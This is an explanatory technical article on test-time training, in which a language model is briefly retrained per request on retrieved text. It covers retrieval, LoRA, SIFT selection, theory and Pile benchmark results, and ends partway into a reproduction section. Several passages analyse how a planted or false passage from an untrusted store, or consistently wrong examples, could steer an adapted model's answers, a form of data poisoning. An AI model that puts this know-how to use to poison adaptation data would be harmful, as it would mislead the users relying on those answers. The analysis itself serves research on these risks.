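# Per-request adaptation of deployed language models to untrusted inputs

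## What it means to adapt a model for one request

Per-request adaptation means briefly retraining a language model for each request. The system gathers some text related to the request (the adaptation data), trains the model on it and generates the answer with the altered model. Researchers classify this as test-time training (TTT), which means training a model while it is in use. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes the usual form as a handful of updates before the answer, after which the system discards the adapted version, so the next request starts from the original model.

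Developers ordinarily train a model and freeze it before deployment, so every request passes through the same fixed system. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this arrangement train-then-infer. A frozen model has to be prepared in advance for every subject, including obscure ones that nobody expected to come up. A system that trains when a request arrives has the advantage that the question is already available during training.

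### One request, start to finish

Suppose a programmer asks how to skip damaged records with a software library that reads tide-gauge files and has only a few hundred users. The model's training data included a few pages about this library and millions about better-known ones, so its unaided answer may well name an option that sounds right but does not exist. But the operator keeps a large store of manuals, forum threads and source code, which includes the library's manual.

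A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The weights are the adjustable numbers that determine how the function behaves. Small models have about a hundred million weights, and large ones have hundreds of billions. In *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models*, Hardt and Sun (2023) built a complete system for changing the weights for each request. It would handle the tide-gauge question as follows.

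A separate model first converts the request into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers that is similar for texts on similar subjects. Hardt and Sun used 1,024 numbers per text and computed them in advance for all 210 million sequences in the training portion of the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books, code and other writing. A nearest-neighbour search then finds the stored embeddings closest to the request's and returns their texts, called the neighbours. For the programmer's question, these might be a page of the manual, two forum threads and the description of another library for ocean data.

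The other library turns up because closeness only approximates relevance. Mitchell warned in a textbook chapter on instance-based learning that a distance that counts every feature can put truly similar items far apart when only a few features matter. The match is even looser for long documents. Hardt and Sun embedded only the opening of a long text but trained on the rest of it as well, so if a manual's first page resembles the request, the model also trains on its last page.

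To train the model, the system then feeds it the nearest text and compares the model's probabilities with the tokens that actually follow. It measures error with the next-token loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose the manual contains the words "set on_error to skip", and the model gives "skip" a probability of 1/16. With logarithms to base 2, the loss on that token is 4 bits. At a probability of 1/2, it would be 1 bit. The loss on a passage is the sum of the losses on its tokens.

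A training step lowers that loss a little. Calculus supplies the gradient, ∇L, which gives for each weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up. The system moves all the weights a short distance the opposite way:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for the weights, and η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. Hardt and Sun used Adam, a common refinement of this rule, with a learning rate of 0.00002 for their GPT-2 models. After the step, the model assigns the passage a slightly higher probability than before, and it may do the same for similar text, including a correct answer about damaged records. The step needs no labeled data because language models are trained by predicting the next token, and Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026) point out in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* that every token of a prompt supplies the same training signal during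 use.

The system takes one such step per neighbour, starting with the nearest. Hardt and Sun found that the reverse order worked significantly worse, even though it would make the most relevant text the most recent. They tentatively explain that the first step is the largest and so should use the best text available. They split texts that are too long for the model into chunks and take a step on each chunk, so a long neighbour updates the weights more times than a short one.

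The model then answers using the adapted weights. The neighbours are not in the prompt, so they can affect the answer only through the changes to the weights. Afterwards, the system restores the original weights. Hardt and Sun considered letting the changes accumulate but decided against it, because that would make sense only if each request resembled the one before, and a question about tax law may follow the one about tide gauges.

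Hardt and Sun measured how well the adapted model predicts text, not whether it answers questions correctly, so the example goes beyond what they tested. Two related scores measure prediction. Perplexity converts the average loss per token into a number of choices. An average loss of 4 bits gives a perplexity of 2⁴, or 16, as if the model were picking blindly among 16 equally likely tokens. Different models split text into tokens differently, which makes their perplexities hard to compare. Bits per byte avoids this problem by dividing the total loss in bits by the length of the text in bytes. Lower is better on both scores, and training on 50 neighbours cut bits per byte by about a fifth. Neither score measures whether the text is true, so a model can score well on a manual that contains errors.

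Hardt and Sun changed every weight in the model. This takes a lot of compute for large models, so later systems often train a LoRA adapter instead. A neural network keeps most of its weights in large tables, or matrices. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves such a matrix W₀ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, W = W₀ + (α/r)BA, where r is the narrow dimension of the thin matrices and α is a scaling constant. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while an adapter for it with r = 16 has about 131,000. *Microfitting* (Ryan, Devine and colleagues, 2026) attaches adapters of 12.7 million weights to a model of 284 billion, roughly one new weight for every 22,000 original ones. Because the original weights are unchanged, the system can restore the model simply by unloading the adapter.

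### Prompting, fine-tuning and lasting change

Another option is to paste the manual page into the prompt. This is in-context use, usually called retrieval-augmented generation when a search supplies the text. The search can be the same, but the weights don't change. Hardt and Sun chose training instead, partly because a standard model's computation grows with the square of the prompt's length, so a prompt with fifty neighbours takes a lot of computation. They also argued that models make good use of retrieved text only if their developers trained them with retrieved text too.

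Recent results weaken the case for training a model on the material in a request. In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026), a model recalled 80% of a hundred facts when they were in the prompt, but only 30% when they were trained into its weights. If the programmer needs the exact name of an option, the prompt therefore seems the better place for it. Training on four worked examples from a legal reading test also failed to raise accuracy. A 27-billion-parameter model scored 72% with the training and 73% without it, and a 4-billion-parameter model scored 58% either way. The two methods can also be combined. In *EASE-TTT* (2026), the system selects the passages of a long prompt that bear on the question, trains the model on them, and then answers with the full text still in the prompt.

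Ordinary fine-tuning uses the same training step, but a developer does it once, before release, on a dataset they chose, and can test the result before anyone uses it. The risk is what Ryan and colleagues call catastrophic forgetting, in which new updates to shared weights overwrite what the model learned earlier. Per-request adaptation with a reset cannot accumulate this damage. But the developer cannot test the adapted model before it is used, because it exists for only one answer and is trained on whatever text the search returned.

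Designers also choose whether to keep the change after the model answers. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) built both kinds of system for image recognition in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*. Their standard version takes ten training steps on an image, classifies it and discards the change, which is reset adaptation. Their online version takes one step per image and starts each image from the weights left by the previous one, which is persistent adaptation. Persistent adaptation worked better on streams of images with the same kind of damage, such as blur or noise, because each image carried some information about the next. It would also carry a bad update over to later images.

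Some arrangements fall in between. Ryan and colleagues train one adapter per document ahead of time, using forty synthetic questions about it, then store the adapter and load it whenever someone asks about that document. Training on one document cannot overwrite another's adapter, but anything that training put into an adapter is loaded again with every question about its document. In *Agentic-TTT* (2026), the system decides each time whether to adapt, answer with the frozen model, or reuse an existing adaptation.

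Much of what people loosely call learning from users consists of a company saving conversations and fine-tuning a later version of its model on them. This differs from adapting a model for one request. Niu and colleagues put it in a separate category because the improvement reaches users only through an offline training run.

### Where the adaptation data comes from

The loop can also use examples supplied with the request, without a document store. Suppose the programmer has four configuration files in the library's old format, along with their new-format versions, and wants a fifth converted. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, turn such pairs into training data by leaving one out. Three pairs serve as examples, and the fourth becomes a practice question with a known answer. Each pair takes a turn as the question,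 and shuffling the examples yields more practice questions. For the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a collection of coloured-grid puzzles, they also flip, rotate and recolour the grids, producing up to 250 training items per puzzle. The method trains the model on the supplied pairs and also keeps them in the prompt when the model answers.

Akyürek and colleagues gave each task its own LoRA adapter by default. When they instead trained one adapter on examples from many tasks, accuracy fell on the grid puzzles but rose on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult language reasoning tasks. Separate adapters therefore do not always give the best accuracy, though there may be other reasons to use them.

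Even without examples or a store, a model can be adapted using the request itself. *SLOT* (2025) takes several training steps on the prompt's tokens before the model answers, adjusting one small added vector that starts at zero and leaving the original weights unchanged. In the tide-gauge case, this could not supply the name of an option, because the question does not contain it. It could at most fit the model more closely to the question's vocabulary and form.

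The model can also produce its own adaptation data. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, in which the system samples 64 answers to a question and treats the most common final answer as if it were correct. Answers that match it earn a reward of 1, all others earn 0, and training makes the rewarded answers more probable. Zuo and colleagues trained on 32 of the 64 answers. They ran the procedure over a whole benchmark for 10 to 80 episodes, with more episodes for smaller benchmarks, and did not reset the model after each question. The method is therefore closer to persistent adaptation, though the same reward could be used to adapt a model for a single request.

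Majority voting can reward a wrong answer. If 30 of the 64 answers name an option "skip_bad" and the others scatter, "skip_bad" wins even if the library has no such option. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) documents that the popular wrong answer then receives the reward and its share of the vote grows from round to round. There is still no formal account of when such votes can be trusted, according to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The method is also still exposed to outside text, because someone else writes the questions the model answers. Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) observe in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that the outcome depends strongly on what those questions contain.

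"Test-time training" also refers to a different technique, in which a model updates a set of "fast weights" as it processes a long text and uses them as a running memory. Akyürek and colleagues call a version of this usage related but distinct, and *Agentic-TTT* also treats it as a separate line of work. These fast weights mainly help a model handle long inputs and are often part of its architecture, whereas the methods above train an existing model for the task at hand.

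### Earlier forms of the idea

The practice of fitting a new model for every query is about fifty years old. Hardt and Sun trace it to papers by Charles Stone in 1977 and William Cleveland in 1979 on what became locally weighted regression. To predict a value at some point q, the method fits a simple curve to the stored data, giving nearby points much more weight than distant ones. Atkeson, Moore and Schaal (1997), in *Locally Weighted Learning*, write the quantity to minimise as C(q) = Σ L(f(xᵢ, θ), yᵢ) K(d(xᵢ, q)), a sum of losses in which each term has a weight K that usually shrinks as the distance d from the query grows. According to Riddle's lecture notes (1999), the fit can be discarded after it yields one prediction, which makes the method a small-scale form of reset adaptation. Early on, Cleveland also proposed robust procedures to remove erroneous points from the fit.

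Léon Bottou and Vladimir Vapnik applied the idea to neural networks in 1992 and called it local learning. For each handwritten digit to classify, they found its nearest neighbours among the training images and retrained only the last layer of the network on those, because retraining the whole network was too slow. In *Locally Regularized Learning Systems*, Bottou recalls that the algorithm was "quite slow" but reached an error rate of 3.3%, the best on their benchmark until another method beat it three months later.

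In dynamic evaluation, which Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues proposed in 2010, a language model predicts a stretch of text, takes a training step on that text, and moves on to the next. *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models* (Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues, 2017) strengthened the method. A word that occurs once in a document is likely to occur again, so recent text is good adaptation data. On a set of Wikipedia articles, the perplexity of the paper's best model fell from 66.1 to 44.3. The paper's update rule has an extra term, λ(θ_original − θ), that pulls the weights back towards their starting values at every step, so old adaptations fade gradually rather than being reset at once or kept in full.

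The term "test-time training" comes from Sun and colleagues' work on images. An image that arrives for classification has no label to train on, so they rotated it by a multiple of 90 degrees and trained the network to predict the angle. The layers trained this way are also used for classification, which improves as a result. *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022) replaces rotation with filling in hidden parts of the image. It also explains that a single image can be enough to train on because the adapted model only has to work on that image, so overfitting to it is acceptable.

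In nearly all of this work, researchers took the adaptation data from a fixed collection they had chosen. Hardt and Sun suggested that training at the moment of use on text "from a trusted data source" might counter data poisoning, the planting of text to change a model's behaviour. A deployed system may have no such source and may instead take its neighbours from the open web, a shared store that many people can edit, or files the user uploads. The page on the tide-gauge library, for example, may sit on a wiki that anyone can change. Even if nobody has checked that page, the training step works the same way on it as on a good manual.

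## Theory: how training on chosen text changes an answer

Training on a passage makes that passage more probable. The person asking cares about something else, namely how the same step changes the probability of an answer, which may share only a few words with the passage. For small changes to the weights there is a simple approximation. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, write it for a series of updates that a system makes before it answers:

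log p_new(y | x) − log p_old(y | x) ≈ Σₜ ⟨Δθₜ, ∇ log p_old(y | x)⟩

Here x is the request, y is one possible answer, and Δθₜ is the change that update number t made to the weights. The gradient on the right is that of the answer's log-probability, not of the loss. The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. (Logarithms in this section are natural ones.)

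Suppose a model had only two weights, the gradient of the answer's log-probability was (2, −1), and an update changed the weights by (0.03, 0.01). The change in the first weight raises the log-probability by 2 × 0.03 = 0.06, and the change in the second lowers it by 1 × 0.01 = 0.01. The log-probability therefore rises by about 0.05, which makes the answer about 5% more probable than before. The effects of several updates add up. This is a first-order approximation, which treats the log-probability as a straight line near the starting weights.

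If each update is a plain training step on one passage, the passage's effect on the answer is η⟨∇ log p(passage), ∇ log p(answer)⟩. A passage therefore makes an answer more probable when training on either one would move the weights in broadly the same direction. Feng and colleagues cite measurements by Hu and colleagues (2025), who trained models on questions and found that this inner product was mostly zero or positive for answers that matched the question in meaning.

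The formula does not depend on whether the passage is true, because both gradients are computed from the model's weights and the tokens in the text. If someone writes in a forum post that users of the tide-gauge library should "set skip_bad to true", training on the post favours that answer in the same way that training on the manual favours "set on_error to skip". Even an accurate passage can do harm: the manual for the ocean-data library may describe its own option correctly, but a training step on it can still make that option's name more probable in an answer about tide gauges.

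The size of the effect depends on how well the two gradients line up and on how long they are. Their length depends partly on how unexpected the text is. When a model gives the next token a probability of p, the gradient with respect to that token's score is 1 − p. A token with a probability of 0.99 produces almost no change, while one with a probability of 1/16 produces a large one. A claim that conflicts with the model's earlier training can therefore produce a bigger step than one the model already predicts well. Adam reduces this difference because it rescales each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients.

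### One passage against nineteen

The numbers in this toy example are invented. A system retrieves twenty passages and takes one training step on each. Only two answers are possible, and before training the model assigns a probability of 55% to the right one and 45% to the wrong one. The log-odds, log(p_right / p_wrong), therefore start at about 0.20. Applying the first-order formula to each answer and subtracting the wrong answer's result from the right answer's gives the effect of each passage on the log-odds.

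Nineteen passages are weakly aligned with the right answer and raise the log-odds by 0.02 each, or 0.38 in total. The twentieth is strongly aligned with the wrong answer and lowers the log-odds by b.

| Strength of the one passage, b | Total change in log-odds | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | +0.08 | 57% |
| 0.50 | −0.12 | 52% |
| 0.70 | −0.32 | 47% |

The single passage outweighs the other nineteen once b exceeds 0.38. For the wrong answer to rank first, the passage must also overcome the correct answer's initial lead, which requires b to exceed 0.58, or 29 times the strength of an ordinary neighbour.

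That ratio is more plausible than it sounds, because the nineteen may be pages that mention the library in passing, while the twentieth answers the exact question in the form the programmer used. The effect also grows with the number of steps. Hardt and Sun's system takes one step per chunk of a long text, so a document of thirty chunks, each with a strength of 0.02, would lower the log-odds by 0.60.

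But being false does not by itself give a passage a larger effect on the answer. Suppose twenty passages address the same question in the same words, but nineteen give the right answer and one gives a wrong answer. If p is the current probability of the right answer, each correct passage raises the log-odds of that answer in proportion to 1 − p, and the false one lowers them in proportion to p. The net change is proportional to 19(1 − p) − p, or 19 − 20p, which is positive until p reaches 95%. Training moves the probability of each answer towards the share of passages that support it, so one false passage in twenty leaves the right answer well ahead. For the wrong answer to become more likely, the false passage needs better alignment or more training steps than the others.

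### Choosing passages that add something new

In *Efficiently Learning at Test-Time*, Hübotter, Bongni and colleagues (2024) object that ranking text by the first-order formula treats two copies of a passage as twice as useful as one. Ranking by gradient alignment is a nearest-neighbour search that uses gradients instead of ordinary embeddings, so both kinds of search can fill every training step with the same information. In their example, a user asks for Michael Jordan's age and number of children, but the two nearest texts both give his age, one as a number and one as a date of birth.

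SIFT instead picks passages by how much they reduce uncertainty about the response. Computing this for a full language model would be impractical, so SIFT uses a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the real one during selection. The surrogate treats the correct scores for the next token as a linear function of the text's embedding, f*(x) = W*φ(x), where the embedding φ(x) is known and fixed and the table of weights W* is unknown. The system then trains the real model on the chosen passages.

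For a set X of chosen passages, the remaining uncertainty about a request x is

σ²_X(x) = k(x, x) − k_X(x)ᵀ (K_X + λ′I)⁻¹ k_X(x)

The function k is the inner product of two embeddings and measures their similarity. The first term is the uncertainty before training, which equals 1 if all embeddings have length 1. The second term is how much the passages reduce that uncertainty. It depends on the similarities between the request and each passage, k_X(x), and the similarities among the passages themselves, K_X. The inverse matrix gives less weight to passages that overlap. I is the identity matrix, and λ′ is the regularisation, which sets how much the model can still learn from a passage after seeing it once.

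SIFT repeatedly adds the candidate that would make σ² smallest given those already chosen. It may choose the same passage again if a second step on it would lower σ² more than any other passage in the store.

To illustrate the difference, let λ′ be 0.01 and the request's embedding be (0.8, 0.6). The store holds two copies of a passage at (1, 0) and one passage at (0, 1). In the tide-gauge example, the first direction might stand for the option's name and the second for where to put it in the configuration file. Each copy has a similarity of 0.8 to the request and the other passage has 0.6, so the two nearest neighbours are the copies.

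| Passages used | Calculation | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 + 0.36 | 1 |
| (1, 0) once | 1 − 0.64/1.01 | 0.366 |
| (1, 0) twice | 1 − 1.28/2.01 | 0.363 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 − (0.64 + 0.36)/1.01 | 0.0099 |

The second copy removes about 0.003, while the less similar passage removes nearly everything that was left. SIFT starts with (1, 0), as a nearest-neighbour search would, and then takes (0, 1). Hübotter and colleagues show that, in general, SIFT chooses a new passage at right angles to the first over a repeat of the first if the new passage's squared similarity to the request is more than λ′/(2 + λ′) times that of the first. With λ′ at 0.01, a similarity of 0.06 would be enough here. With λ′ at 10, SIFT would take the second copy instead, because the surrogate would then learn so little about a passage from one step that repeating it would help more than adding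 the new one.

They also prove that redundancy can make a nearest-neighbour search arbitrarily ineffective. In their construction, the store holds endless copies of d different passages whose vectors are at right angles, and the request resembles one passage twice as much as each of the others, so the search returns only that passage. With d = 1,024, the number of dimensions in their experiments, 99.6% of the uncertainty would remain however long the training went on. They admit that the construction is extreme but argue that the same information now appears in many places online.

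SIFT's correction increases the influence of a passage that differs from the others, even when that passage is false. If the worked case is extended to nineteen copies at (1, 0), one passage at (0, 1) and twenty training steps, a nearest-neighbour search gives the lone passage one step. Applying the SIFT rule twenty times gives it nine, because the other nineteen passages contain nothing about the second half of the request. The uncertainty formula cannot prevent this because it contains only embeddings, so two passages with the same embedding and opposite advice reduce σ² by the same amount.

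### What the SIFT guarantee covers

Hübotter and colleagues prove that SIFT's uncertainty falls towards the lowest level the store allows. They call this level the irreducible uncertainty, σ²_∞. It is the part of the request's embedding that no combination of stored passages can reproduce, so it is zero if the store covers every aspect of the request. After n choices,

σ²ₙ(x) − σ²_∞(x) ≤ O(λ′ log n) / √n

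The proof assumes that a passage removes no more uncertainty when added to a large selection than when added to a smaller part of it, a form of diminishing returns called submodularity. By a classic result, picking the best passage each time then achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reduction in uncertainty that the best possible selection of the same size would achieve. The total information that n passages can provide also grows only with the logarithm of n. If each new passage kept removing a sizeable amount of uncertainty, the total would soon exceed that limit, so the gains must fade. They fade only when the store contains no more useful information about the request.

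Submodularity can fail in theory, though Hübotter and colleagues found that it held in practice on the Pile. The surrogate is a bigger assumption. A separate theorem shows that, with high probability, the surrogate's predicted probabilities differ from the correct ones by at most a multiple of σₙ(x). That multiple grows with the square of the vocabulary size, about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2, so the bound is far too loose to give a useful number. The convergence bound is also loose. Its full form grows with the square of the number of embedding dimensions. For fifty passages in 1,024 dimensions, with λ′ at 0.01 as in the main experiments, it exceeds 14,000, although the uncertainty can never exceed 1. These theorems justify preferring some selections to others, but they do not certify any particular answer.

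Tests with GPT-2 give better support. In these tests, σₙ had a correlation of about 0.4 with the trained model's prediction error, even though it came from a separate embedding model. SIFT's selections also gave better predictions overall than nearest neighbours. In practice, SIFT searches only the 200 nearest texts to save time, so 200 near-copies of one page could still exclude every other text.

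### What training adds to reading the examples

A model can also infer a pattern from examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. Theorists have used small models to study whether training adds anything to this, because the question is hard to analyse for a full-sized model.

Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Training Provably Improves Transformers as In-context Learners*, solve a case with a transformer reduced to one layer of linear attention. Each example consists of d numbers and a result, which a hidden linear rule β computes from them. Developers have pretrained the model on many such rules. At test time it sees n examples of a new rule in its prompt and takes one training step on k more. As a share of ‖β‖², the squared size of the rule, its error without training is about d/(n + d). With the best step size, training reduces this by about

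k/(k + d) × d³/(n + d)³

Training makes up for a lack of examples in the prompt, so it helps less when the prompt already has many. When k equals d, training lowers the error from 0.80 to 0.54 if the prompt holds a quarter as many examples as the rule has dimensions, and from 0.50 to 0.44 if it holds as many examples as dimensions. With four times as many examples as dimensions, the error stays at about 0.20.

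In the more general version of the result, the gain also grows with the mismatch between the pretrained weights and the new rule, which helps someone with an unusual task. But Gozeten and colleagues measure error as distance from whatever rule produced the examples, and they assume that every example follows that rule exactly. If someone made up the examples to fit a false rule, the same equation would give the model's progress towards that false rule, and the progress would be greatest where the rule departs most from earlier training.

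Pretrained weights can be a worse starting point than weights of zero. One step from zero gives the lower error when k/d exceeds (α + 1)²/(α + 2), where α is n/d. For a prompt with half as many examples as dimensions, the crossover comes at k = 0.9d. A single step can change the weights only in a very restricted way, which is not enough to undo a poor starting point. Gozeten and colleagues saw the same crossover when they trained a GPT-2 architecture on artificial linear problems. Real language tasks depend far more on pretraining than these problems do, so the result does not justify starting from scratch.

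Linear rules are a narrow test. Kuwataka and Suzuki (2025), in *Test time training enhances in-context learning of nonlinear functions*, let the result depend on the input through an unknown curve: y ≈ g(⟨β, x⟩), where both the direction β and the polynomial g change from task to task. They compare training with an earlier account of how a one-layer transformer learns such functions from its prompt. That mechanism picks up the direction but mixes in unwanted powers of ⟨β, x⟩, which leave an error that no number of examples removes. Their own method uses the examples to fit a small LoRA-style change to the attention layer and then retrains the layer after it, so the model can learn the new curve as well. Apart from noise, its error is at most of order

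1/√m + √(r^1.5 / N)

with logarithmic factors left out. Here m is the width of the network, N is the number of examples, and r is the number of dimensions in which β can vary. Four times as many examples halve the second term. The advantage holds over one particular in-context mechanism in a one-layer model, and larger transformers may have better ones. Kuwataka and Suzuki's trained model also ignores the examples when it finally answers, whereas Akyürek and colleagues keep them in the prompt.

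More training steps do not always help. *A Decision-Theoretic View of Test-Time Training* (Wakayama, 2026) treats the errors a model makes on the examples in its prompt as a mixture of patterns, some of which the trainable weights can fit more easily than others. T training steps fit a share 1 − (1 − ρλ)^T of a pattern with strength λ, where ρ is a scaled step size. Two steps fit 75% of the pattern if ρλ is 0.5, but only about 10% if ρλ is 0.05. The ideal share is λ/(λ + λ*), where λ* is the ratio of noise to signal, because fitting a noisy pattern completely also fits the noise.

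For a single pattern, Wakayama's condition for training to beat in-context learning is that training must fit less than twice the ideal share. Suppose the ideal share is 30%, which makes the limit 60%. With ρλ at 0.5, one step fits 50% and improves the prediction, but a second step raises this to 75% and makes the prediction worse than it would be without training. No fixed number of steps can be best for both clean and noisy prompts, and extra steps cannot produce a correction that the chosen weights are unable to express.

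Wakayama tested this on a small language model, distilgpt2, with 2,000 artificial tasks. Each prompt had ten pairs of digits related by a hidden shift, such as "add 3", and in the noisy tasks each label had a 55% chance of being replaced by a random digit. The mean squared error was 0.0747 without training and 0.0734 with eight training steps. Choosing the number of steps from the prompt, with fewer for noisy prompts, lowered the error to 0.0719, only 4% below the error without training. A second test varied which parts of the model to train. Training the parts that best fitted the examples often did little to improve the answer to the actual question. This agrees with the first-order formula, in which an update helps an answer only if it lines up with that answer's gradient.

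### Why it can help on familiar subjects

These theories mostly explain how training helps with unfamiliar tasks. But Hardt and Sun's neighbours came from the Pile, and a large model has probably seen similar text already. *Specialization after Generalization* (Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues, 2025) suggests that even large models have too few weights to represent everything they have seen equally well. Such a model stores many concepts in overlapping form and cannot interpret all of them correctly with one set of weights. Training on neighbours lets it concentrate on the few concepts that matter for one request, but makes it worse at handling the rest.

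The analysis uses two numbers, d₁ for the concepts in the world and d₂ for the dimensions in which the model represents them. In one constructed example, a model trained on everything has an average squared error of 1 − d₂/d₁, so 1,000 dimensions for 10,000 concepts leave an error of 0.9. A model trained on k neighbours has an error of order σ² s log(d₁/s)/k, where s is the number of concepts active in any one input and σ² is the noise in the labels. For fixed s, k and σ², this error grows only logarithmically with the total number of concepts.

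The second result depends on three hypotheses: that texts close together in the model's representation share concepts, that a few concepts explain a whole neighbourhood, and that training finds a solution that uses only those few. Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues checked these on images. Each group of fifty neighbours contained about 180 active concepts, but a classifier restricted to about 40 of them did as well as one that used the full representation. They also warn that the method may converge slowly, or not at all, if the labels are very noisy or a hypothesis fails.

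In a test on handwritten digits, retraining the last layer for each image raised accuracy from 98.6% to 99.0%. But when ten of these retrained layers were each applied to the whole test set, their average accuracy was 36%. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the equivalent drop was from 78.3% to 77.0%. An adaptation that improves one answer can therefore make many others wrong, which is a reason to reset the model between requests even when all the text is sound. The theory also predicts that larger models gain less from retraining because they have more room for each concept, and the gain did shrink with model size in tests on both images and text.

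### Where the approximations stop holding

First-order approximations fail when the weights move too far. In the earlier example, two possible answers each have a probability of 50%. If training raises the log-odds of one answer by 0.1, the first-order formula predicts that its log-probability will rise by 0.050, and the exact increase is 0.049. If training raises the log-odds by 3, the formula predicts an increase of 1.5, which would mean a probability of 224%. The true probability is 95%. The same problem arises with repeated steps on one passage, because the passage's gradient shrinks and changes direction as the passage becomes more probable. Ten copies therefore do not have ten times the effect of one.

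The approximation can be very good for modest changes. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reports first-order errors between about 0.0007 and 0.018 for four models of 7 to 34 billion weights, with the smallest errors in the two largest models. But the measurements cover only two simple tasks, one of which is judging the sentiment of film reviews. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that several earlier studies used linear models of fine-tuning without measuring how closely real training follows them.

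Hübotter, Bongni and colleagues compare the single training step with a full optimisation that penalises moving away from the original weights. The distance between the two outcomes is at most the learning rate η times the change in the gradient from one point to the other. The outcomes therefore agree while the gradient stays nearly constant, but may differ when the learning rate is large or the loss is sharply curved. The gradient is less likely to stay nearly constant over fifty steps than over one. When Hübotter and colleagues took all fifty steps on the single nearest text, predictions became worse than with no training, and the larger of two GPT-2 models overfitted sooner.

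Changing the order of the passages also tests the formula, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Hardt and Sun got worse results when they reversed the order, which suggests that their updates interacted. Hübotter, Bongni and colleagues found that order had no effect on final performance, even though their learning rate for GPT-2 was two and a half times as high. Nobody has explained the disagreement, so it is unclear how closely fifty real steps follow the formula.

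A small change in probability can also produce a very different answer. A system that always outputs the most probable token will switch from "on_error" to "skip_bad" when the probability of "on_error" falls from 50.1% to 49.9%, and that choice affects everything it writes afterwards. The formula may predict the change in log-probability accurately and still be little help in predicting how different the two answers will be.

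The theories that allow for errors in the examples also assume that those errors are random, a limitation that small steps do not remove. Kuwataka and Suzuki's labels are too high or too low with equal probability, and Wakayama's corrupted labels are random digits. Random errors tend to cancel out or at least look like noise, but someone who wanted to mislead the model would make the errors agree. If all ten pairs in a digit prompt followed "add 4" when the correct rule was "add 3", the prompt would look clean, and a method that takes more steps on clean prompts would take more steps toward the wrong rule.

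## Benchmark experiments: how much quality is gained

Theory suggests when training on retrieved text should help, but not by how much. Researchers have measured the gain on benchmarks, using adaptation data from curated collections, worked examples or the model's own activity. Their results therefore describe how well the method works when nobody is trying to mislead the model.

### Predicting text from the Pile

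Hardt and Sun published the founding experiment in May 2023. They took 42,916 texts, about a fifth of the Pile's test set. For each text, they trained the model on up to 50 neighbours, as described earlier, and then scored the adapted model on that text.

They tested GPT-2 (117 million weights), GPT-2 Large (774 million) and GPT-Neo (1.3 billion). GPT-Neo's developers had trained it on the whole Pile. GPT-2's training data resembled the Pile's web pages but not its code. The results for GPT-2 Large, in bits per byte, include these:

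| Dataset | Original model | Neighbours in the prompt | Training on neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole Pile | 1.07 | 1.06 | 0.85 |
| GitHub code | 1.95 | 1.88 | 0.51 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.15 |
| Enron emails | 1.44 | 1.28 | 0.72 |
| Wikipedia | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Common Crawl web pages | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| BookCorpus2 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Training lowered the overall score by a fifth and the score on code by nearly three quarters (lower is better). The geometric mean probability that the model gave to the correct next byte of code rose from about 26% to about 70%. Most of the improvement came from the first 20 neighbours.

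The gains were largest on kinds of text that were missing from the model's pretraining data. On code, GPT-Neo, which was pretrained on the Pile, ended at 75% of its original score, while GPT-2 Large ended at 26% (lower is better). GPT-Neo got about 1% worse on the parliamentary proceedings and on school mathematics. Part of GPT-2's gain therefore came from learning kinds of text that its pretraining had left out. Current models have usually been trained on a lot of public code, so they probably have less to learn from adapting to it.

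Training on neighbours also made GPT-2 Large worse on BookCorpus2, a collection of books. Dynamic evaluation, a baseline that trains the model on the first half of each text and scores it on the second half, did better than training on neighbours on BookCorpus2 and on two other datasets, one of older books and one of YouTube subtitles. This may be because a novel's opening chapters contain its characters and style, which other novels don't.

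Two features of the experiment could have inflated the gains. The first is duplication. About 4% of a sample of 10,000 validation texts had a near-exact match in the store. If the loss on those texts fell to zero, nothing else improved, and all texts counted equally, the average loss would fall by only 4%, so near-duplicates cannot explain a fall of 20%. They could matter more for code, where copying is common, but Hardt and Sun did not break the 4% down by dataset.

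The system also chose the neighbours using the same text it then had to predict, which a real system can't do because that text doesn't exist yet. Hardt and Sun therefore split each text in two, used the first half to find neighbours and scored GPT-2 on the second. The score was 83% of the original model's, compared with 82% without the split, so this shortcut had little effect. The check does not deal with duplicates, though, because a copy found using the first half will usually contain the second half too.

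A bigger limitation is that better prediction does not guarantee a better answer. Suppose the right answer to the question about damaged tide-gauge records is 400 bytes long and the model predicts it at 1 bit per byte, for a total loss of 400 bits, 4 of which come from the name of the option. Training could raise the loss on the name to 8 bits, cutting its probability from 1/16 to 1/256, but improve prediction of the other words enough to lower the total to 320 bits. The score would improve by a fifth, but the model would be far less likely to name the right option. Hardt and Sun suggest code generation as a promising task for testing the answers themselves.

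### A reproduction with fewer neighbours

Zhou, Lindqvist and Li (2025), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated the main experiment on a smaller scale. They reused the published code and embedding model, so their study might not reveal a mistake in either.

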